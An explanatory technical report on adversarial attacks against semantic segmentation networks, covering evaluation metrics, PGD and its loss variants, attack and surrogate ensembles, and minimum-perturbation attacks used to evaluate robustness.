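# Ensemble adversarial attacks against semantic segmentation networks

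## Segmentation networks, adversarial perturbations and three kinds of ensemble attack

Semantic segmentation assigns one class from a fixed list, such as "road", "person" or "sky", to every pixel of an image. Its safety-critical uses include driverless vehicles and medical diagnosis. Neural networks perform the task well on ordinary images but, like networks that classify whole images, they are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to the pixel values that are too small for a person to notice but can make most of the output wrong. An ensemble attack combines several attack methods, or several models, to find these perturbations more reliably than one method on one model does. The term covers at least three procedures, which researchers do not always distinguish.

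### What a network outputs and how to score it

A segmentation network returns one raw score, called a logit, per class for each pixel. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write this as a function $f$ from an image of $w \times h$ pixels to a grid of $w \times h \times K$ numbers, where $K$ is the number of classes. The class with the highest logit is the prediction for that pixel, and the grid of predictions is the segmentation map. For a street scene of 1024 × 512 pixels and 19 classes, the network produces about ten million logits and 524,288 predictions.

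The simplest measure of quality is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that receive the correct class. If $m_a$ is the predicted class of pixel $a$ and $y_a$ the correct one, then

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{a}\mathbb{1}[m_a = y_a].$$

Large regions dominate this number, so most papers also report intersection over union (IoU). For one class, IoU divides the pixels that the network correctly gives that class (true positives, TP) by all pixels that either belong to the class or receive it, which adds the false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Averaging over classes gives the mean IoU, or mIoU. With several images there are two ways to average, and Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, give them separate names. For $N$ images and $C$ classes,

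$$\text{CmIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n (TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})}, \qquad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}.$$

CmIoU pools pixel counts over the whole test set before computing IoU, and is the usual meaning of "mIoU" in papers. NmIoU computes IoU within each image and then averages the results.

Suppose there are two images of 10,000 pixels each and two classes, bird and background. The first image contains a large bird of 4,000 pixels, the second a small one of 100. An attack erases the small bird completely, so that its pixels all become background, and leaves the large bird alone. Pixel accuracy is still 99.5%. For CmIoU, the pooled IoU of the bird class is 4,000/4,100 and that of the background 15,900/16,000, which average to 98.5%. For NmIoU, the second image has a bird IoU of zero and a background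 IoU of 99%, so it scores 49.5%, and the average over both images is 74.8%. Only the last figure gives much hint that one of two birds has disappeared, and Halmosi and colleagues found a bias of this kind in real defended networks. (The NmIoU formula leaves a 0/0 for any class that is absent from both an image and its prediction, so an evaluation has to adopt some convention for that case. Here both classes occur in both images.)

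Three datasets recur in this literature. PASCAL VOC consists of internet photographs with 21 classes, including background. Cityscapes consists of road scenes from car-mounted cameras, with 19 classes. ADE20K is the hardest of the three. Croce and colleagues report that the same network design, trained with much the same recipe, reaches an mIoU of roughly 75% on clean PASCAL VOC images and 32% on clean ADE20K images.

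Scores from different papers are hard to compare directly, partly because pixel accuracy and CmIoU can differ widely for the same network. Halmosi and colleagues report that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so a network that labels every pixel as background would have 74% pixel accuracy but a CmIoU of about 3.5%. Differences in preprocessing can also change a network's score. Halmosi and colleagues scale the longer side of each PASCAL VOC image to 512 pixels, while Croce and colleagues resize to 512 × 512 and then crop to 473 × 473.

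### What an attacker may change

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$. A perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The cap applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once. Croce and colleagues state the attack as a constrained maximisation:

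$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{a}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^{wh\times c}.$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any value, $c$ is the number of colour channels, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network gives the correct class a lower score. The attacker wants to increase the number of wrong pixels, but uses the loss instead because that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, though it is poorly suited to attacks on segmentation. In this version of the problem, any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a particular wrong map and minimises the loss towards it.

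Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many local maxima. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the network, add up the loss over all pixels, and compute the gradient of that sum with respect to every input value.
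3. Move each input value by a fixed step α, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Push any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection in step 4,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\textstyle\sum_a\mathcal{L}(f(x^t)_a,y_a)\big)\Big).$$

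Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack starts at the clean image with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches 108 after four iterations and stays there. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would rarely do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and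 Hein (2020) later traced serious overestimates of robustness, even in classification, to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

The defence that most evaluations now test, adversarial training, comes from the same paper by Mądry and colleagues. It computes perturbed images against the network's current weights, trains the network on them, and repeats this as the weights change. Attack quality therefore matters both in building the defence and in testing it.

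### Many predictions under one perturbation

An attack on an image classifier has to change only one decision, while a complete attack on a segmentation network has to flip the predictions of 100,000 pixels or more with the same δ and ε. The gradient in step 2 is a sum of contributions from all these pixels, and a change that raises the loss at one pixel may lower it at another. Because PGD follows only the sum, it can raise the total loss considerably while the predictions in some region of the image remain correct.

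The first attacks on segmentation were nevertheless very effective. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that hides people in Cityscapes scenes. Its target map gave each person pixel the class of its nearest non-person neighbour and left all other pixels unchanged. With a perturbation budget of about 10 out of 255, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the rest. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treated every pixel as a separate target and reduced one network's mIoU on PASCAL VOC images from 65.5% to 4.1%. Randomly shuffling the same perturbations left the mIoU at 65.5%, so the drop depended on how the changes were arranged and not on their size alone.

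In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Arnab, Miksik and Torr tested eight architectures on two datasets in what they describe as the first rigorous evaluation of such attacks. Even a perturbation limited to 0.25 on the 255-point pixel scale, which usually disappears when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, lowered the IoU of every network they analysed by at least 9% in relative terms.

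None of these experiments needed an ensemble, because one reasonable attack is often enough against an undefended network. The difficulty of flipping every pixel's prediction matters more for adversarially trained networks, where a moderate score after an attack could mean that the network is robust or that the attack's optimisation got stuck.

### Access and transfer

PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must have the network's weights. This white-box access is the natural setting for an evaluation, since developers testing their own network have its weights. A black-box attacker has neither the target's weights nor its gradients. The attacker can query the target and adjust the perturbation according to its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a known model, the surrogate, and apply it to the unknown one, the victim. Success on a model other than the one used to compute the perturbation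 is called transfer.

Adversarial attacks do not transfer reliably between segmentation networks. In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran PGD on DeepLabv3, a common segmentation network, with a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC. The perturbed images cut DeepLabv3's mIoU by 87.5%, but they cut the mIoU of FCN, an older network with a different internal structure, by only 12.7%. Such a failed transfer is weak evidence of how FCN would fare under an attack that used its own gradients. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in an adversarially trained photograph classifier, which kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

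### Three procedures that share a name

An attack ensemble runs several attacks separately on the same model and keeps, for each image, the most damaging result. The attacks do not share gradients, and the aim is to find how badly a known model can fail within the perturbation bound ε. Croce and Hein built the best-known example for image classification, AutoAttack, from three gradient-based attacks and one that uses only the network's outputs. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses the phrase in the same sense. For segmentation, Halmosi and colleagues run ten attacks on every image.

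A surrogate ensemble attacks several known models jointly, with the aim that one perturbation also fools a model the attacker cannot inspect. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, do this by adding up the models' losses. For a targeted attack with desired output $y^\star$, they minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y^\star\big)$$

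over δ within the budget, where $f_1,\dots,f_N$ are the surrogates and the weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each one counts. The combining happens before the gradient step, so a single perturbation comes out. Xie and colleagues had already tried a cruder relative of this in 2017: they added together perturbations from different networks and found that the sum often transferred better. What a surrogate ensemble tests is whether knowledge of several models can replace access to the victim.

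The composed attack is the kind most likely to cause confusion. It combines several techniques into one update rule, computed on one model. He and colleagues alter the input at random, smooth the gradient and add momentum within each PGD step on a single surrogate. They call the result both an "ensemble attack" and an "attack-ensemble", and contrast it with ensembles of surrogate models. An attack ensemble in the sense of Liu and colleagues runs attacks side by side and keeps the worst outcome, which this method does not do. Like a surrogate ensemble, the composed attack aims to improve transfer, but it does so through a better update rule on one known model.

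Structured attacks are an alternative to these procedures that involves no combining. In this report, the term means an attack that works on one model and exploits some feature specific to segmentation: the pixel-wise output, the regions that objects occupy, or the processing of the image at several scales. This usage is not standard; Arnab and colleagues use "structured" for models that include a conditional random field, a component that encourages related pixels to take compatible classes. The categories also overlap in practice, because the members of an attack ensemble may themselves be structured attacks. Such an ensemble can beat plain PGD by a wide margin even if combining the attacks contributed little.

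### Why keeping the worst result helps, and what it cannot show

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on two images and records the pixel accuracy that remains.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Attack B | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Lower of the two | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Either attack alone would suggest a network that keeps 40% of its pixels right. Choosing the lower result for each image gives 15%. The choice is legitimate because a white-box attacker could make it too, by trying both perturbations and using the one that does more harm. All of the gain comes from disagreement between the attacks. If A had done better than B on both images, adding B would have changed nothing except the computing bill. (The image-by-image choice also works for NmIoU. CmIoU pools pixels across images, so there the best choice for one image depends on the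 others.)

Croce and Hein applied the AutoAttack ensemble to more than 50 image classifiers. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. These results do not show how much of the difference comes from combining attacks, because AutoAttack also contains better individual attacks than many of those papers had used and may use more computation. A fair test would compare the ensemble with the best single attack run for the same total number of iterations.

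However many attacks go into it, the worst case over an ensemble is still only an upper bound on true robustness. Write $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_M$ for the perturbations that the $M$ attacks find for one image. All of them lie within the budget, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{Acc}(x+\delta)\ \le\ \min_{k}\text{Acc}(x+\delta_k)\ \le\ \text{Acc}(x+\delta_j)\quad\text{for every } j,$$

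where the first minimum runs over valid images only. The left-hand side is the true worst case. The middle is what the ensemble reports, and another attack can lower it but never raise it. Averaging over images preserves the inequality.

In segmentation, an ensemble may overestimate worst-case accuracy because it keeps one whole perturbation per image and cannot merge two. If attack A fools the network only on the left half of an image and attack B only on the right half, each leaves 50% accuracy and so does the ensemble, although another perturbation might fool the network on both halves.

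A robust accuracy near zero is conclusive for the images and budget in question, because anyone with the network can check the perturbed images, but a robust accuracy of 50% is only an upper bound that a stronger attack might lower. Even strong ensembles for classification have overestimated robustness. When Liu and colleagues had a program choose the attacks and their iteration counts automatically, it improved on the best known robustness evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. For segmentation, the ensemble of Croce and colleagues contains no black-box attack, and they warn that it may overestimate the robustness of defences that work by making gradients uninformative.

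## The individual attacks that an evaluation ensemble combines

An attack ensemble improves on its individual attacks only when they fail in different cases, so its value depends on what each attack optimises and where it tends to get stuck. Most attacks in current ensembles are versions of PGD with a different loss. Researchers designed these versions because the usual loss, cross-entropy summed over all pixels, can keep rising while the number of wrong pixels stays the same. A smaller group of attacks changes the step rule, or searches for the smallest perturbation that works instead of the most harmful one within a size limit.

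### Why summed cross-entropy is a poor objective

For a single pixel, let $u_1,\dots,u_K$ be the logits and $p_1,\dots,p_K$ the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them, with $y$ the correct class. The cross-entropy is $\mathcal{L}_{CE}=-\log p_y$. Its derivative is $p_y-1$ for the logit of the correct class and $p_k$ for the logit of any other class $k$. Croce and colleagues bound the length of this gradient from both sides:

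$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\ \le\ \|\nabla_u\mathcal{L}_{CE}\|_2^2\ \le\ (1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y).$$

Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls towards zero, so the most badly misclassified pixels have the most influence on the next update. This does little harm in image classification, but in segmentation the pixels that the attack has already fooled can outweigh the rest of the sum.

Suppose a network with two classes gives one pixel a probability of 0.01 on its true class and another pixel 0.6. The first is already misclassified, and the second is still correct. The gradient has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$, which is 1.40 for the misclassified pixel and 0.57 for the correct one. If a colour value affects both pixels equally strongly but in opposite directions, PGD changes it in the direction that raises the misclassified pixel's loss, because it follows the sign of the summed gradient. The imbalance grows as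 more pixels become misclassified. When 70% of the pixels resemble the first and 30% the second, the misclassified ones account for 85% of the combined gradient length.

Adding more classes does not change these lengths much. With 21 classes, the length depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability, but it stays between 1.01 and 1.40 for the lost pixel and between 0.41 and 0.57 for the correct one. These figures cover only the part of the gradient that comes from the loss. The full gradient also depends on how strongly each pixel's logits respond to the image, which varies across the scene and does not depend on the choice of loss.

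The loss values have the same problem. Lowering the misclassified pixel's true-class probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the total cross-entropy, while lowering the correctly classified pixel's from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only 0.41, even though this flips its prediction. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep increasing the loss on already misclassified pixels indefinitely.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, and found that misclassified pixels accounted for most of the total loss throughout. They therefore judged convergence by the share of misclassified pixels rather than the loss.

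Plain PGD can still succeed, but slowly, as the small contributions from correct pixels accumulate over many iterations. On Cityscapes, Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet they had trained on perturbations from three-step PGD. Its mIoU was 28.8% after 10 iterations of plain PGD, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Running more iterations with the ordinary loss can therefore achieve some of what a better loss does, which makes comparisons at unequal iteration counts hard to interpret.

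### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD splits the pixels at each iteration into those that the network currently classifies correctly and those that it does not, and gives the two groups different weights. With $m_a$ for the predicted class of pixel $a$ and $T$ for the total number of iterations, the loss at iteration $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SegPGD}=\frac{1-\lambda_t}{wh}\sum_{a:\,m_a=y_a}\mathcal{L}_{CE,a}+\frac{\lambda_t}{wh}\sum_{a:\,m_a\ne y_a}\mathcal{L}_{CE,a},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

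In the first iteration $\lambda_t$ is zero, so the loss includes only correctly classified pixels. The weight on misclassified pixels then rises towards one half, where both groups count equally and the attack is equivalent to PGD. (The common factor of one half makes no difference, since PGD discards the size of the gradient.) Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules between the same end points and found all three schedules similarly effective.

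If $\lambda$ stayed at zero, the loss would omit wrong pixels, and an update aimed at other parts of the image could turn them back to correct. Small fixed values of $\lambda$ have a milder form of the same problem. The schedule is meant to make new pixels wrong early and keep them wrong late. However, it also brings back the original imbalance. In the two-pixel example, with 100 iterations, the lost pixel again has the larger weighted gradient from iteration 59 onwards.

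The single-step version tests the idea fairly cleanly, because it differs from FGSM only in dropping the pixels that the network misclassified before the attack. On PASCAL VOC, it lowered the mIoU of a normally trained PSPNet to 30.8%, compared with 36.8% for FGSM. On an adversarially trained PSPNet, the figures were 54.0% and 55.3%. With 100 iterations, SegPGD lowered the mIoU of adversarially trained PSPNets by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points more than PGD did, depending on how Gu and colleagues had trained the network.

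CosPGD replaces the two groups with a continuous weight. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *CosPGD*, wanted an attack whose effect spreads over the whole image. The method multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the network's output for that pixel and the one-hot vector $e_y$, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In the notation of Croce and colleagues,

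$$\mathcal{L}_{CosPGD}=\frac{\langle\sigma(u),e_y\rangle}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2\,\|e_y\|_2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}=\frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE},$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid that squeezes each logit separately into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel that the network classifies confidently and correctly has a weight near 1, and one that is confidently wrong has a weight near 0. In between, the weight changes gradually, so a pixel that has only just crossed over to the wrong class still counts. SegPGD treats that pixel exactly like one that is hopelessly wrong.

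The Jensen-Shannon loss, one of three that Croce and colleagues propose, needs no separate weight. It measures how far the predicted distribution $p$ lies from $e_y$ by comparing both with their average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $m$ is the average distribution, not the segmentation map. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has a ceiling, at $\log 2\approx0.69$. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is

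$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{JS}}{\partial u_k}=\tfrac12\,p_y\log\!\Big(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\Big)\,(\delta_{yk}-p_k),$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 if $k=y$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $p_y\log p_y$ goes to zero as $p_y$ does, so a hopelessly wrong pixel drops out of the sum by itself. For the two pixels of the example, the gradient lengths are 0.032 and 0.166, and the correct pixel now has about five times the influence of the lost one. With the earlier mix of 70% lost and 30% correct pixels, the lost ones account for 31% of the combined length instead of 85%. The same property makes the loss unsuitable for training, since a network learns little from its worst mistakes if they produce no gradient. Croce and colleagues kept cross-entropy for adversarial training.

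Masked cross-entropy is the bluntest remedy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MCE}=\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j u_j=y\big]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{CE}.$$

Only pixels that are still classified correctly contribute to the loss, each with its ordinary cross-entropy, so the two gradient lengths become 0 and 0.57.

Adding a third pixel to the example shows how these losses differ. This pixel is only just misclassified, with a probability of 0.45 on its true class. The table gives the gradient length for each pixel. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the sign step removes the overall scale. The CosPGD row uses softmax probabilities instead of the sigmoid and treats the weight as a constant.

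| Loss | Lost (0.01) | Just wrong (0.45) | Correct (0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| SegPGD, iteration 1 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| SegPGD, iteration 100 of 100 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CosPGD | 0.014 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.032 | 0.205 | 0.166 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The pixel at 0.45 is most at risk of becoming correct again. Masked cross-entropy excludes it, so a step that lowers the correct pixel from 0.6 to 0.55 may also raise this one from 0.45 to 0.55, adding a correct pixel. The next iteration includes it in the loss and pushes it back down, and the two pixels can alternate in being correctly classified. The Jensen-Shannon loss gives the pixel at 0.45 more weight than the correct one. With two classes, its gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.32, so it helps keep recently misclassified pixels misclassified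 while also attacking correct ones.

Masking also makes the loss discontinuous. In the two-class case, a pixel contributes 0.69 just before the probability of its correct class falls below 50% and nothing just after, so each newly misclassified pixel lowers the loss that the attack is meant to increase. This complicates APGD, Croce and Hein's variant of PGD, which adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving. Croce and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the mask only when they compute the gradient.

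They conjecture that the right amount of masking depends on the perturbation budget. With a large budget, the attack can push misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely revert, and masking them lets the gradient focus on the remaining pixels. With a small budget, most pixels are either still correct or barely misclassified, so a loss that includes all of them should do better. If they are right, it makes sense to combine the masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon losses in one ensemble, even against the same network.

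### A loss aimed at mIoU

All the losses above treat every pixel alike, whatever its class, which suits an attack on pixel accuracy. CmIoU is harder to attack because it pools counts across images, so the effect of changing one image depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that has a separate term for each image.

For class $s$, let $N_s=TP_s+FN_s$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to it in the whole test set. The denominator of the IoU is then $N_s+FP_s$, and since $FP_s$ cannot be negative, dropping it can only raise the fraction:

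$$\text{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s}\ \le\ \frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class $s$. Averaging over the $K$ classes and writing $TP_{si}$ for the true positives of class $s$ in image $i$ gives

$$\text{CmIoU}\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}=\frac1K\sum_i\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_s}\,TP_{si}.$$

The bound is therefore the class-balanced accuracy, the average over classes of the share of pixels that the network gets right. The attack can lower it one image at a time, because each correct pixel of class $s$ adds the same amount, $1/(KN_s)$, wherever it occurs. A differentiable loss again has to stand in for the count of correct pixels, here masked cross-entropy:

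$$\mathcal{L}_{MCE\text{-}Bal}=\frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j u_j=y\big]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{CE}.$$

In practice Croce and colleagues take $N_y$ from the training images, so that the attack uses no statistics of the test set.

The weights can be very uneven. If the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC shared equally the 26% of pixels that are not background, a pixel of any of them would weigh 57 times as much as a background pixel. An attack with these weights will leave a large stretch of background correctly classified if that lets it misclassify a bicycle. This is a good way to lower CmIoU but a poor way to lower pixel accuracy. The weighted attack compensates for a weakness of the unweighted losses, which can score well by breaking up the largest regions while rare classes remain correctly segmented.

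The bound's tightness depends on the false positives it leaves out. For a network that labels all of PASCAL VOC as background, the class-balanced accuracy is 1/21, or 4.8%, which is close to its CmIoU of 3.5%. With two equally large classes and half of each misclassified as the other, the class-balanced accuracy is 50%, but the CmIoU is only 33%. Reducing the bound to zero also reduces CmIoU to zero. Until then, the loss does not depend on which wrong class a pixel is assigned to, although a well-chosen wrong class can lower CmIoU further.

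Houdini, a 2017 attack by Cissé, Adi and colleagues, takes a different route to the metric. It scores whole segmentation maps. Let $g(x,y)$ be the score that the network gives the correct map, $g(x,\hat y)$ the score of the map it actually predicts, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ the task error, for example one minus the IoU. The surrogate loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{H}=P_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y).$$

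The second factor, the task error, changes in jumps. The first factor, the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds the margin between the two scores, is smooth, so the product has a gradient. That gradient fades once the wrong map scores far higher, which limits the influence of predictions that are already badly wrong, much as the Jensen-Shannon loss does. In principle, Houdini could also reflect the false positives missing from the class-balanced bound, though the task error only scales the gradient without changing its direction. Halmosi and colleagues mention Houdini among earlier attacks but do not include it in their set of ten.

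### Changing the step rule and leaving out the softmax

Two of the ten attacks, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, are new attacks by Halmosi and colleagues. PAdam stands for projected Adam. Adam is an optimiser, common in neural network training, that sets a separate step for each variable using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. PAdam uses Adam to update the perturbation and, like PGD, projects the result back into the budget after every update. Both attacks run for 200 iterations with a step size of 2/255.

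PAdam-CE uses plain cross-entropy, with all the faults described above, but is useful in an ensemble because of its optimiser, Adam. PGD moves every input value by the same amount at every step, even where the gradient keeps changing sign, and APGD chooses one step size for the whole image. Adam takes smaller steps on values whose gradient fluctuates than on those whose gradient is consistent. PAdam-CE may therefore succeed on images where cross-entropy is adequate but the other attacks fail because of their step sizes. It also avoids the reversion problem of the masked attacks because it uses no mask.

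PAdam-Cos changes the loss as well. With $F$ for the function that returns the logits, it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \text{CosSim}\big(\text{OneHot}(y),\,F(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \text{CosSim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\|b\|_2}.$$

Despite its similar name, this attack differs from CosPGD, which uses the cosine to weight each pixel's cross-entropy. This attack uses the cosine as its whole objective and computes it on the logits, without a softmax or sigmoid.

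This could help against pixels that are correct and very confident. Every loss in the table above passes through the softmax, which leaves almost no gradient when $p_y$ is close to 1. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient length is 0.014 for cross-entropy, masked or not, and 0.005 for Jensen-Shannon. A network with large logits can therefore look robust to all of these attacks only because their gradients have vanished. For example, if a pixel has logits 5 and 1, where the first belongs to the correct class, multiplying both by ten leaves the prediction unchanged but shrinks the cross-entropy gradient from 0.025 to about $6\times10^{-18}$. The gradient of the cosine, taken for this pixel alone, shrinks only from 0.038 to 0.0038. Halmosi and colleagues do not give this as their reason for the attack, but the difference follows from the formulas.

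The version of the Croce ensemble that Halmosi and colleagues ran contains a close relative, the masked spherical loss. It scales the logit vector of each pixel to length one, lowers the entry for the correct class, and leaves out pixels that are already wrong. For a single pixel, that entry, $u_y/\|u\|_2$, equals the cosine in PAdam-Cos. The two attacks differ in the mask and the optimiser, so they probably overlap more than their names suggest. (In the same list, "balanced cross-entropy" refers to SegPGD's weighting of right and wrong pixels, not to weighting by class.)

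### Searching for the smallest perturbation

DAG, ALMAProx and PDPGD solve a different problem. They fix the damage and minimise the size of the perturbation:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{C}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)>0,$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive once the output is wrong enough, for instance on 99% of the pixels.

DAG (dense adversary generation), the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, treats every pixel as a separate target. At each step it follows the gradient of only the pixels that are still classified correctly, and it stops when none are left or it runs out of iterations. This is an early form of masking, applied to a margin between logits instead of cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues describe DAG as roughly SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, and it is open to the same reversion problem. When they gave a version of DAG a fixed budget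 and as many passes through the network as SegPGD, SegPGD was more effective against both adversarially trained networks they tested. DAG may still add something to an ensemble because its margin loss does not saturate with the softmax. Halmosi and colleagues run it for up to 200 iterations with two step sizes, 0.001 and 0.003, which brings their set to ten attacks if each setting counts as one.

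ALMAProx comes from *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation*, a 2023 paper by Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed. It requires that the network misclassify 99% of the pixels. The method moves this constraint into the objective with an augmented Lagrangian, a sum of penalties whose weights rise while their conditions are unmet. It then alternates between a gradient step on the penalties and a "proximal" step that reduces the perturbation's norm. A mask lets the method ignore a small share of pixels.

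The rising weights distinguish ALMAProx from the fixed losses. Under cross-entropy, a correctly classified pixel with a small gradient has little influence, and among the reweighting schemes only SegPGD changes that over time, through its general schedule. Under ALMAProx, a pixel gains influence if it stays correctly classified for many iterations. The method could therefore find perturbations for images in which a few regions are especially hard to misclassify. PDPGD, by Matyasko and Chau, also separates the norm from the penalties but uses a different optimisation scheme that updates the perturbation and the penalty weights together. Rony and colleagues adapted it to segmentation by giving each pixel its own constraint.

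These attacks do not respect a fixed budget, so an evaluation has to make them fit. Halmosi and colleagues shrink any perturbation $\delta^*$ that is too large until its largest entry equals ε:

$$\delta=\delta^*\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta^*\|_\infty}\Big).$$

(Their formula takes the maximum where the budget requires the smaller of the two perturbations.) If ALMAProx needs a perturbation of 5/255 to make the network misclassify 99% of an image's pixels and the budget is 8/255, no shrinking is necessary and the image has a robust accuracy of at most 1%. If it needs 12/255, the evaluator multiplies the perturbation by two thirds. The scaled attack is valid, but it is not guaranteed to cause many misclassified pixels, because the method never optimised for damage at 8/255. Minimum-perturbation attacks should therefore contribute most on images that are far from robust and least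 on images near the budget limit.

Croce and colleagues compared ALMAProx with their own attacks under its own criterion, the share of images on which an attack cannot make 99% of the pixels wrong within a given budget. On 160 random PASCAL VOC images and a normally trained network, ALMAProx, APGD with masked cross-entropy and the Croce ensemble performed about equally well. On an adversarially trained network, at the very large budget of 32/255, APGD succeeded on every image, while ALMAProx failed on 77% despite using 500 iterations to APGD's 300. This is strong evidence against using ALMAProx alone on a defended network of that kind. It is weaker evidence against including ALMAProx in an ensemble of ten attacks, where it needs to beat the others on only some images.

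### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Work on single white-box attacks has continued since these ensembles appeared. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, refine the division that SegPGD makes. They sort pixels by their history during the attack. The True Region contains pixels that have been correct at every iteration so far, the Boundary Region those that were correct at first and that the attack has flipped at least once, and the False Region those that were already wrong on the clean image. At iteration $i$ of $N$, the three regions have weights

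$$\lambda_{True}=\frac{2N-i}{2N},\qquad \lambda_{Boundary}=\frac{i-1}{2N},\qquad \lambda_{False}=\frac{1}{2N}.$$

Over 100 iterations, the weight on the True Region falls from 0.995 to 0.5, the weight on the Boundary Region rises from 0 to 0.495, and the weight on the False Region stays at 0.005. A flipped pixel remains in the Boundary Region even if it reverts, so the attack keeps pushing it toward misclassification, while putting almost no weight on pixels that the network misclassified before the attack.

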